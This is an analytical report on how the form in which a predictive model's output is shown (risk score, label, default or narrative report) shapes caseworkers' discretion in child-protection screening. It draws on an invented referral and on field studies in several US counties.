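# Report or risk score: how the form of a model's output affects human discretion in welfare decisions

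## What a welfare model can hand to an official

Welfare agencies decide, case by case, who gets money, services or help finding work, and which families a social worker should visit. Many now give the officials making these decisions the output of a model, which is software that finds patterns in the records of past cases and applies them to a new one.

Screening a child-protection referral is one of these decisions. A teacher, a nurse or a relative tells the agency about suspected abuse or neglect, and staff either screen the referral in for investigation or screen it out, which closes it. US agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to the federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a post on a child-welfare blog. Staff usually screen out a referral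 because it contains no allegation of abuse or neglect, gives them too little to act on, or belongs with another agency. Those tests leave room for judgement. Agencies screened in 57.6% of referrals in 2017, and Child Welfare Monitor attributes much of the fall since then to changes in policy and practice.

Officials who check benefit claims similarly choose whether to pay, ask for more proof, or open an inquiry. In an employment office, a counsellor decides what kind of help each jobseeker gets. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes an algorithm that Austria's Public Employment Service used to inform that decision.

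### Discretion at the front line

The standard account of these officials is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. He calls public workers "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in doing so, as social workers, teachers, police officers and judges do. Legislators and senior managers set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but front-line workers make choices within those limits, and together their choices determine what the agency does. Lipsky argues that public policy is partly made in the crowded offices where they work.

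Caseload shapes that discretion. Social workers are trained to respond to the individual, but they have too many clients and too little time, so they sort people into types and develop a routine for each. A model's output gives them another ready-made way to sort people. Green describes the resulting dilemma for agencies, which owe everyone both equal treatment under rules and attention to circumstances that no rule foresaw. Agencies are drawn to models because they expect consistency, which is much the same reason models worry people, since a model cannot adapt to a case unlike those behind its rules. Lipsky thought in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

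Discretion here means the official's freedom in practice to choose among lawful actions. An official who is allowed to depart from a model's advice has less discretion than the rules grant if they have two minutes per case and a manager who questions every departure.

### One referral in eight forms

The following referral and all its numbers are invented. A school nurse phones about Leo, aged six, who has come to school hungry three times in a fortnight and says he was alone at home on two evenings. The agency's records show that staff screened out a referral in 2021 and investigated another in 2023 without finding neglect. Leo's older sister spent four months in foster care in 2020, and his mother has received income support since 2022. A model uses these records, but not the nurse's call, to estimate a 14% chance that the agency will remove Leo from home within two years.

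| Form | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| Probability | "Chance of removal from home within 24 months: 14%" |
| Ranked score | "17 out of 20" |
| Label | "High risk" |
| Flag | A red mark beside Leo's name in the queue |
| Recommendation | "Screen in" |
| Default | "Screen in", already ticked, with a box for reasons if the official unticks it |
| Narrative report | "Staff screened out a referral in 2021 and investigated another in 2023 without finding neglect. An older sister spent four months in foster care in 2020. The mother has received income support since 2022. In about one in seven families with similar records, the agency removes the child within two years." |
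| Automatic verdict | "Investigation opened. Letter sent to the family." |

A probability gives the percentage chance of a stated outcome over a stated period. It is the most informative numerical form, but it still leaves a good deal out. Because the agency carries out removals, the 14% is a forecast of the agency's own conduct as well as of the family's troubles. It also doesn't show whether a visit this week would help Leo. The official still has to decide how much risk justifies an investigation. Past data can't settle this, because it depends on how bad it is to miss a neglected child and how bad it is to investigate a family for nothing.

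A ranked score gives a case's place in an order. Each step on Leo's scale holds a twentieth of past cases, so a 17 puts him above 80% of them and below the top 15%. The score doesn't show the size of the risk. If removals were rarer, the same 17 could correspond to a 2% chance of removal. The official has to estimate that chance, and the answer may be surprising. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied a real tool of this kind in Douglas County, Colorado, which predicts removal within 24 months on a scale of 1 to 20. Scores below 9 corresponded to a chance under 5%, and the maximum score of 20 to a chance of 35%, so about two in three children with the top score would be expected to stay at home. Douglas County's screen showed the percentages next to the score. Without them, staff would have had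 to guess.

A label replaces the number with a category. Someone has to set the cut-offs, and in Leo's agency "high risk" begins at 16. An official who sees only the label can't tell a 16 from a 20, yet a 15 and a 16 look like different kinds of family. The term "high risk" also conveys a judgement, and it applies to Leo even though the model gives him an 86% chance of staying at home. To use the label well, an official needs to know the cut-off and how close the case is to it.

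A flag marks a case for attention but gives no further information. On a benefit claim, the reason might be an income figure that does not match tax records or a loose resemblance to old fraud cases, and the official has to find out which. A less obvious defect is that a claim with no flag looks as if someone had cleared it, when the model has merely not selected it.

A recommendation names the action to take. Before 14% could become "screen in", someone at the agency who never heard the nurse had to weigh missed neglect against needless investigation and decide that 14% was enough. The official has to reconstruct that reasoning before having any basis to disagree. A default builds the same action into the software. If the official does nothing, Leo's case goes to investigation. Screening him out mostly takes initiative, since it requires only a click and a written reason.

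A narrative report is connected text: a summary, a chronology, or the evidence for and against an action. It can hold far more than a number, but somebody or something has selected the contents, and the order and phrasing give some facts more weight than others in ways that are hard to see. Leo's report says that staff investigated in 2023 "without finding neglect". A version that stopped after "investigated another in 2023" would be just as true but would make his mother look worse. Without the last sentence about similar families, the official would also have to estimate the likelihood unaided. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output, so someone must check the text against the file to catch errors such as an invented foster placement.

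When a verdict is automatic, a person gets involved only afterwards, if the family objects. Green points out that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to complain.

Every row of the table uses the same records and the same 14% probability. But when the official receives a default instead of a probability, the agency has already decided which probabilities count as high and what to do about them.

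None of the eight forms of output contains the nurse's call. The Douglas County tool had the same gap, drawing on 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records but nothing from the current referral. Teams of caseworkers there read the family's history, read the new report and discussed it before opening the score. They spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of these meetings and found that caseworkers supplied information the tool lacked: whether the person reporting was trustworthy or in the middle of a bitter divorce, which services the family already received, whose house the child slept in, and what a child of that age can reasonably do alone.

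A language model's report may cover some of this, because the model can read case notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) studies language models applied to child-welfare documents. Practitioners among its authors saw value in extracting case histories and warning signs from the documents, particularly compared with risk models that produce a single prediction. That is a professional opinion about usefulness, not a measurement of anyone's decisions. Leo's report and score rest on identical records in the invented example, but in real agencies the report often draws on richer material than the score. An official who decides differently with a report may therefore be responding to the extra facts and not to the prose.

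### Number or text, description or advice, advisory or binding

Both numbers and text can either describe a case or prescribe an action. Leo's report would become prescriptive if it included the sentence "This referral should go for investigation", even with every other word unchanged. A score of "14%" prescribes nothing, but a score does prescribe an action if the agency's scale runs from "1: visit today" to "5: close". Experimenters have isolated the difference between description and prescription by giving people the same assessment in both forms.

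A label such as "high risk" is worded as a description, but in an office where everybody investigates high-risk cases, it works as an order to investigate.

An agency's rules, rather than the wording of a model's output, determine whether the output binds the official. One county may show a score of 17 purely for information while its neighbour requires an investigation for any score above 15. A written report can also be binding, if a benefit office has to adopt the assessor's conclusion. Agencies under criticism tend to stress that their tools are advisory. According to Green, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania maintains that its screening tool, which predicts removal from home, does not dictate decisions and that supervisors have full discretion over them. Replacing a score with a report may therefore not change how far the output constrains the official.

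### How advice turns into the decision

In an algorithm-assisted decision, an official weighs the model's output with other information and can depart from it. In an algorithmic decision, the output determines the result, either because a rule requires it or because officials almost never depart from it. The second cause is more troublesome because no one has to announce it. The law has its own way of distinguishing the two types of decision.

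Suppose officials in Leo's agency at first read each file before opening the recommendation, and depart from the recommendation in 12 of every 100 cases. Then referrals double, and officials start opening the recommendation first and turning to the file only when something looks odd. Managers ask for written reasons only when someone departs from the recommendation. A year later, officials depart from it in 1 of every 100 cases, although the manual still describes it as advice.

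Each step in that story has a basis in the literature. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites work by Wagner and colleagues on officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skill to make their own, and adds that people may follow the computer to reduce their responsibility. The Douglas County transcripts include a small example of pressure from supervisors. One team worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out.

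Officials may rarely depart from a model's output because the model is good and they would have reached the same answers alone, so a low rate of departure does not prove that the change has happened. Deference means adopting the output when the official would have decided otherwise without it, so detecting it requires some evidence of what the official would have decided. Douglas County's procedure provides some, because the teams discussed the case before looking at the score.

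Green thinks the ambiguity suits agencies. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public grew concerned. The agency can then take credit when the tool works well and blame the counsellor when it does not.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its quality warrants. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, nobody reads the nurse's account of Leo closely because he has no flag. In an error of commission, the official follows wrong advice against the evidence, for instance by accepting "screen out" even though the nurse has described a burn.

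Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) traces the term to experiments in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed the human alternative. Other early experiments found that laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than equivalent human advice, so it isn't safe to assume that a new group of officials will show either tendency.

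Kahn and colleagues used a military task to measure how often people abandoned a right answer after bad advice or kept a wrong one after good advice. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. The 236 West Point cadets were less prone to these errors than comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but they could not establish this. They also cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This matters to anyone buying a better model, because users have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

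Both failings can occur in the same office. Green concludes from a broad body of experiments that people judge the quality of algorithmic output poorly, so they discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. If Green is right, urging officials to depart from the model more often will mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other. There is also contrary evidence, some of it from welfare work. Green notes an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

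Telling good advice from bad is harder than these terms imply. A Douglas County team screened out a referral with a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns behind it were in the past and that the agency had already investigated them. Whether this was aversion or sound judgement depends on how informative the score was in that case, which we cannot tell from the transcript. Only a long run of cases could discredit a probability, so Leo staying at home would not prove the 14% wrong. But if the model's output is "screen in", an investigator can later call it a mistake in that one case.

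A model can also change decisions without anyone following or rejecting it. Green reports that in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk relative to other considerations. Because the score is on the screen, an official in Leo's agency might ask how dangerous the home is before asking why there was no food in it, even if the official disagrees with the score every week.

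## Showing a risk score: how officials read the number and what it changes

Douglas County's tool is one of several related models that child-protection agencies in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California use to turn a household's records into a score from 1 to 20. The score ranks the household relative to others, but it looks like a mark out of twenty and officials often treat it as one.

### How old case files become a score

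Developers begin with old referrals whose outcomes they know. Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a tool from another Colorado county in a trial, and describe its development in *Better Together?*. Its developers used about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each pairing one child with one referral. For each record, they listed what the agency's files held about the household: earlier referrals, investigations and stays in foster care, along with demographic details and some use of social services. They left out race, ethnicity and disability. Then they marked whether the agency had removed the child from home within two years. They chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files, although staff have some discretion over it.

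Next comes a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. With 460 facts, as in Douglas County, it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

Here p is the child's chance of removal, each x is a fact from the records, and each b is the weight that fact carries. An ordinary regression picks whatever weights fit the past cases best. With hundreds of overlapping facts, some of those weights would reflect accidents in the old data, so the developers used a penalised version called the lasso. It picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

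misfit to past cases + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|)

The second term is a penalty on the size of each weight, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A fact keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. All other weights become exactly zero.

Leo's 14% could come from the following invented weights. Every child starts at −4.0, the value of b₀. His sister's time in foster care adds 1.3, the 2023 investigation 0.4, his mother's income support 0.3 and the 2021 referral 0.2. The total is −1.8, which converts to 14%. Without his sister's stay in foster care, the estimate would be about 4%, so most of Leo's predicted risk comes from something the agency once did about another child. In the real tools, too, most of the predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection, according to Grimon and Mills.

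In the last step, the developers replace each estimate with the number of its group, from 1 for the lowest twentieth of cases to 20 for the highest, which discards information. If a referral names several children, each gets a score, but the screen in the county Grimon and Mills studied displayed the highest score most prominently. A team discussing a six-year-old might therefore be looking at an older brother's score.

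Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for their county's model. This means that if someone picks at random one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score therefore ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round, before anyone has considered the new allegation. Grimon and Mills also checked the scores against hospital records that the developers did not have, and found that children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. This shows that the score carries information about danger as well as about the agency's habits.

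### Equal steps in score, unequal steps in risk

Each score covers the same number of cases, but the difference in risk between one score and the next varies widely. In Grimon and Mills's county, the chance of removal was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. The risk therefore rose by about one percentage point per step on average between 1 and 15, and by nearly seven points per step between 15 and 20.

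Household income shows the same pattern. If a country's households are ranked by income and divided into twenty equal-sized groups, the tenth and eleventh groups earn much the same, while the top group earns far more than the one below it. Removal is rare and most families have little chance of it, so the low and middle scores separate families whose risk differs only slightly, while the high scores cover everything from moderate to severe risk.

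Risk does not rise in proportion to the score, so an official who reads it as a mark out of twenty will misjudge the risk. A 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10. In Douglas County, a score of 8, just below the middle of the scale, stood for less than a seventh of the risk at 20. The same score also meant different risks in different counties, since a 20 meant 35% in Douglas County and 48% in the other.

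Both counties put the percentages on the same screen as the score, which ought to have prevented these mistakes.

### What Douglas County's caseworkers did with the number

Eiermann and colleagues could watch officials at work because Douglas County was running an experiment in which it chose at random which teams could open the score. The county videotaped 52 meetings soon after introducing the tool. The 41 surviving recordings cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams with the score. Every caseworker had received three hours of training, which explained what the score left out and made clear that it did not require any particular action. The training did not cover the technical details, and some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the materials. One said a high score meant that "there's a lot of risk factors".

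Teams responded to the score differently depending on whether it matched the view they had formed before opening it. When it matched, they said so and moved on. One caseworker said that a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense". Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned a score it agreed with. But if a team has misjudged a family and the score happens to be wrong in the same direction, the team has no reason to look again.

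Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed people. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, opened the score, found an 8 and did not find it helpful. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. A third used the word "useless". The team with the 8 was judging it by its position on the scale, but a family with that score had less than a one-in-twenty chance of removal. That is fairly clear information about the family's history, even if it doesn't settle what to do about a new allegation.

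The caseworkers never discussed the percentages. Grimon and Mills noticed the same in their county, where workers knew that risk rises unevenly with the score but apparently talked only about the number from 1 to 20. Eiermann and colleagues offer two explanations. The score was the most prominent thing on the display, and the percentages in the middle of the range may have differed too little to seem worth mentioning. No team agreed on a threshold, such as investigating whenever the chance was above 10%. The fairly narrow lesson for an agency choosing a display is that putting a probability beside a score doesn't get officials to use the probability. They might still use one that appeared alone, but neither county tried that.

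Teams engaged most closely with a score when it surprised them. They would guess it before looking, and when the score differed from their guess, they usually explained it away. Their main arguments were that the model relied too much on the past, put too much weight on particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and lacked information about the circumstances. One team screened out a neglect case with a score of 19, and a caseworker pointed out that the child did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had "eventually made it home from school that day".

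Some of these arguments were sound, such as the point that the score could not reflect a child's fresh injury. Others were mistaken because caseworkers often assumed that the model used parents' criminal records, which it did not. One caseworker reasoned that a score was "probably low" because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model had no record of the charge. Nobody could correct such a theory, because the screen did not show which records had raised or lowered the score. Officials in Grimon and Mills's county were not shown this either. When officials see only a number, they have to supply the reasons themselves, and they can easily choose one that lets them keep their decision.

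Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed after staff saw the risk score, both towards investigation. In the first, a team had meant to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued from evidence the team had already read, pointing to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching but might not. In the second, the team had meant to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable screening it out, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose a joint investigation.

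A statistical test is consistent with this picture but adds little to it. Eiermann and colleagues regressed the screening decisions on the scores and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02, with p = 0.72). But the sample is small, and a rough calculation from the standard error (0.04) can't rule out a threefold difference in the odds of investigation between a score of 1 and a score of 20. The association also doesn't show whether the score influenced decisions. A team could ignore the score and still investigate more high-scoring families, because it reads the same history that the score is based on. Or the score might change several decisions in both directions and produce no overall association. Measuring influence requires a comparison with teams that never saw the score.

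The transcripts have other limits. They come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch the recordings. They also capture only what people said aloud. Teams were guessing the score before they opened it, so expecting a high score could have affected a discussion without anyone mentioning it. Still, the transcripts record real decisions about families, and in most of them the team commented on the score without changing its decision.

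### Three comparisons with no score at all

Three field evaluations suggest that showing officials a risk score has at least some value. They are Grimon and Mills's trial, a randomised evaluation by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), and a comparison made possible by a software problem, which Haim and Vaithianathan describe in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026).

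| Study | Who decided what | With the score | Without it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams in a large Colorado county, screening referrals from November 2020 to March 2022 | Usual records plus a score from 1 to 20 | Usual records; random assignment by household | 4,681 children |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors in Northampton County, deciding over 14 months which cases needed closer scrutiny | Standard case records plus a risk score | Standard case records; random assignment | 4,752 referrals |
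| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams in a large county in the western US, screening referrals | Morning sessions after December 2021: usual records plus a score from 1 to 20, a colour and a risk label | Afternoon sessions: usual records | About 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a referral |

None of the three studies gave officials a written report in place of the score, so they can show what happens when a score is added to the case file, but not whether a written report would have done better or worse.

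### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The Colorado trial measured what happened to the children. Each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the trial compared families whose score was always available with families whose score never was. Workers did not have to open the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records and combined six measures into an index of harm: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits linked to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and diagnoses of maltreatment. Where teams had access to the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not, about nine times this difference.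 Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13.

These results are encouraging but not especially firm. If the score had no effect, a gap in injuries at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, though other methods gave similar results. The February 2026 version also leaves out 544 children, included in an earlier draft, whose referrals went to overflow meetings where workers didn't open the tool. The most striking difference was in the share of children in the worst 1% on the harm index, which was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that test beforehand.

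In this larger county, teams that could see the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. A child with a 19 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a 4, whether or not the team could see the score. Yet children seem to have fared better when the team could see it. The missing association between score and investigation in Douglas County therefore looks less surprising, and less informative, than it did on its own.

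### How a score might help without anyone following it

Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams choose different families to investigate, on grounds other than the score itself. Their main test compares the children whom teams screened out with and without the score. Because of random assignment, the two groups of families started with the same danger on average. The agency did not investigate the screened-out children, so later differences between them should reflect which children the teams left out. Screened-out children came to less harm when teams had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, apparently because the teams had become better at recognising families they could safely leave alone. This result is borderline, but evidence from a separate source supports it. Investigators found injuries on 6% of screened-in children when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it did.

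The flat line is easier to accept given that a child in more danger may not benefit more from a visit. Many families with very high scores already have an open case. Of the children with the top score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation may achieve little. The law also limits how far a team can follow the score. A team cannot investigate a family, however bad its history, if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, and it must investigate an allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history.

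The score may have changed what teams discussed. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams typed during their meetings. With the score available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate". In Leo's case, a score of 17 might lead someone to ask where it came from. The team would find the sister's months in foster care and ask what had changed at home since 2020. The answer could make them more or less concerned, and it would affect their decision more than the score itself.

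The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. The changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose which groups of words to count. When they trained a model to tell from the topics in the notes whether a team had seen the score, its AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Better evidence is that almost all the reduction in harm was among harder cases: those whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", those that took at least 15 minutes, and those in which the child had recently been to hospital. One would expect this if the score spared people some searching through old files and left them more time to think.

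The score itself did have some effect in one group. When teams could not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams could see it. Perhaps a low score prompted teams to question an assumption. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the result supports only tentative conclusions.

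To see whether outcomes would have improved further if the teams had always followed the score, Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, under assumptions that favoured the rule. For plausible benefits of an investigation, children still did slightly better when workers used the score as they liked, although the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A trial of such a rule would be stronger evidence, but the law would not have allowed it. The simulation still weakens the common complaint that officials waste a predictive score when they depart from it.

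### Northampton, where action followed the score

The pattern in Colorado did not recur in Northampton County, which complicates the explanation. Baron and colleagues found that giving supervisors the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, while little changed for children at lower risk. This is what one would expect if officials used the score as a guide to whom they should act on. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

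So it cannot be a general rule that scores work even when officials don't follow them. Several differences between the two places might explain the contrast. Northampton's supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, while the Colorado teams were deciding whether to open an investigation. That decision depends on whether the report meets a legal test, and a family's history often has no bearing on the test. A supervisor choosing which cases to scrutinize has more room to act on history. The Colorado workers also decided in groups of about five and had to agree unanimously, which gave anyone who distrusted the score a chance to say so. These explanations are guesses, since no one has varied the stage of the decision or the size of the group while holding the score constant.

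The Northampton pattern doesn't prove deference, either. A supervisor who sees a very high score might reread the file more carefully and find a good reason to arrange services. Services would then rise among high scorers, just as they would if the supervisor had acted on the number alone. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether the extra placements rested on evidence that would have justified them without the score. The changed decision over the lacerations in Douglas County is a small example of closer attention leading to the same result as deference.

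The fall in later reports could reflect more foster care placements even if nothing improved for the family, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that neighbours and teachers were worried about. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found only a 5% drop in repeat referrals, which could easily be chance, alongside the larger fall in injuries. They argue that repeat referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching a family. On that view, the Colorado hospital data are a better measure of children's safety than a count of new referrals.

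If officials respond to high scores from a tool trained to predict removal by removing more children, the scores will look more accurate the next time someone checks them, because the extra removals will count as correct predictions. To find out whether the tool still works, an agency needs to test it against an outcome that its own staff do not control.

### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

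Effects measured over a year or so may not last. The study by Haim and Vaithianathan provides the most direct evidence on this, though it is the weakest of the three. They report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but did not change decisions about higher-risk ones. They also report that the effects were modest, appeared mainly in the first months, and then faded.

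The paper's results do not fit together well. In a regression in its appendix, the investigation rate was about 4 percentage points lower for very low-risk referrals when the score was available, which could be chance, and about 5 points higher for high-risk ones. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which compares how morning sessions changed after the launch with how afternoon sessions changed. But according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that design impossible. Without it, nobody can tell how much morning and afternoon teams differed before the launch. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both. According to one table, children were less likely to return to the agency's attention when teams used the tool, but according to another they were more likely to.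 Vaithianathan also helped develop this family of tools, which is a reason to want the discrepancies cleared up, though not to dismiss the work.

The fading is still interesting, because teams consulted the score more as time went on. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have already learned what they could from the score, or may have opened it out of habit without paying attention. They also mention that the predictions may have become less accurate. An agency would need to respond very differently to each of these. If workers had learned from the score, it would have served its purpose, but if they were ignoring it, a log showing that they opened it every morning would overstate its influence. The Colorado trial doesn't resolve the question. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial and none for those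 who entered in the last quarter, but they could follow that last group for only a short time.

Agencies that want a score to keep its influence can tie an action to it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest presuming an investigation above a certain level of risk. Allegheny County already does something similar, since the highest scores from its tool trigger a default screen-in that supervisors may override. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines that tool.

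The morning teams' screen also coloured each score from green to red and labelled it from "very low" to "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below each change of label with referrals just above it, whose predicted risk was almost the same. At the change from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red), investigations overall and formal investigations both became more common. Most of the other changes made no difference, and at the change from "very low" to "low" investigations unexpectedly became less common. One clear increase among several tests is weak evidence, but some of the apparent effect of a score may come from its colour or label.

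### Was it the number or the reminder?

The Colorado trial raises a similar doubt. Workers there could look up nearly everything the model used, with or without the tool, so the score only summarized facts they already had and perhaps prompted them to read the details. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't separate these two effects. The benefit may have come from the difference between a 6 and a 17, or from seeing any score at all, which reminded everyone that the family had a history.

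Two pieces of evidence suggest that something about seeing the score mattered. Workers in both groups looked up the referral in the same way, so opening the tool cannot explain the difference. And for 11% of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to see it but could not because it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the control group. Neither fact shows that the size of the score mattered. But teams' behaviour sometimes varied with the score. For example, the increase in talk about time occurred only for families with middling and high scores. Grimon and Mills take this as a sign that the value mattered at least partly.

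Whether a report could replace a score depends on why the score helped. If the benefit came from the ranking, a written summary without a number would lose it. If it came from turning people's attention to the family's past, a few sentences might work better, since they could name the sister's stay in foster care, which readers could only guess at from a score of 17. But the sentences would take longer to read in a meeting that allows about 15 minutes per family, and they would raise problems of selection and phrasing that a number avoids. The teams in Colorado, Northampton and the morning sessions had the score or the ordinary file. An experiment could settle the question by giving some teams the score, some a short chronology drawn from the same records, and some both.

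## Replacing the number with a label, a default or a recommended action

The Colorado teams saw a score and then decided for themselves what to do. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, attaches an action to the highest and lowest scores. Its staff have worked with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, and several research teams have studied how they use it.

Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever an allegation meets its legal definition of child abuse, so the tool can affect decisions only on the remaining referrals, where staff have a choice. These mostly concern neglect and made up 85% of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. A call screener takes down the report, reads the family's records and runs the tool, whose score from 1 to 20 ranks the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years. A supervisor then makes the final decision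 on whether to investigate. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

### One scale, three screens

According to an April 2024 research summary by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, the tool shows staff the number only if neither of two "protocols" applies.

| Referral | What the screener sees | What the software preselects |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol", no number | Screen in |
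| Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out |
| Any other | The number | Nothing |

Leo's score of 17 would appear as a number, with no decision preselected. If he scored 18, his screener would see the label "high-risk protocol" and the software would have preselected an investigation. Because Leo is six, even a score of 5 would appear as a number.

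The high-risk label hides the number near the top of the scale, where the number is most informative. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, the chance of removal rose by nearly seven percentage points with each step near the top. If risk rises similarly on Allegheny's scale, the label covers families whose risks differ widely.

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff also need a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk-protocol referral, but not to screen in a low-risk-protocol one. So from a score of 18 upwards, a label replaces the number, the software preselects an action and staff need approval to refuse it. If staff investigate more families from that score upwards, nobody can tell from the investigation rate which of these changes was responsible.

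The cut-offs have changed. The first version labeled referrals with a removal score of 18 or more "mandatory screen-in" and had no rule for low scores. In November 2018 the county added the low-risk protocol for scores below 10 where every child was over 11. This initially covered only about 4% of referrals, and in October 2019 the county widened it to the rule in the table. Rittenhouse and colleagues give this history in a note to their July 2026 article, though the main text states a narrower rule (a score below 11 and no child under 12). At the end of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use but gave no cut-offs.

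### Who built the tool and who evaluated it

Much of the evidence comes from people with some connection to the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that the county hired to build it, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein was a member. Both co-wrote the three-author study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consultancy.

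The county also commissioned the main outside evaluation. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes a competitive contract with Stanford University to evaluate the first version independently. Allegheny County DHS (2024) summarises a second evaluation by the same researchers, who found that the agency opened 20% fewer cases after neglect referrals. This fall is hard to attribute to the tool, because case openings fell by a similar proportion after abuse referrals, where the tool plays no part in the screening decision.

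Two other groups, both based largely at Carnegie Mellon University, used the county's data but had no contract to evaluate the tool. One group included Alexandra Chouldechova, who had earlier written about the tool with Vaithianathan. These ties are a reason to read the studies' assumptions closely. The county also deserves some credit for disclosing an embarrassing fault, which made the most useful of the studies possible.

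### How often staff refused the default

Despite its name, a "mandatory screen-in" was a default, and supervisors often overrode it. The county's research summary cites a 2018 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these screen-ins. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, put the figure at 21.0% of the children who had the label up to May 2018, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, put it at 34%. These two figures differ partly because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted the labels that staff saw, some of them wrong, while Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores and a longer period.

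The label covers the top three of the scale's twenty steps, which should be 15% of cases, but 29.3% of the children in Cheng and colleagues' data had it. One likely reason is that a high score for one child puts the label on every sibling in the referral.

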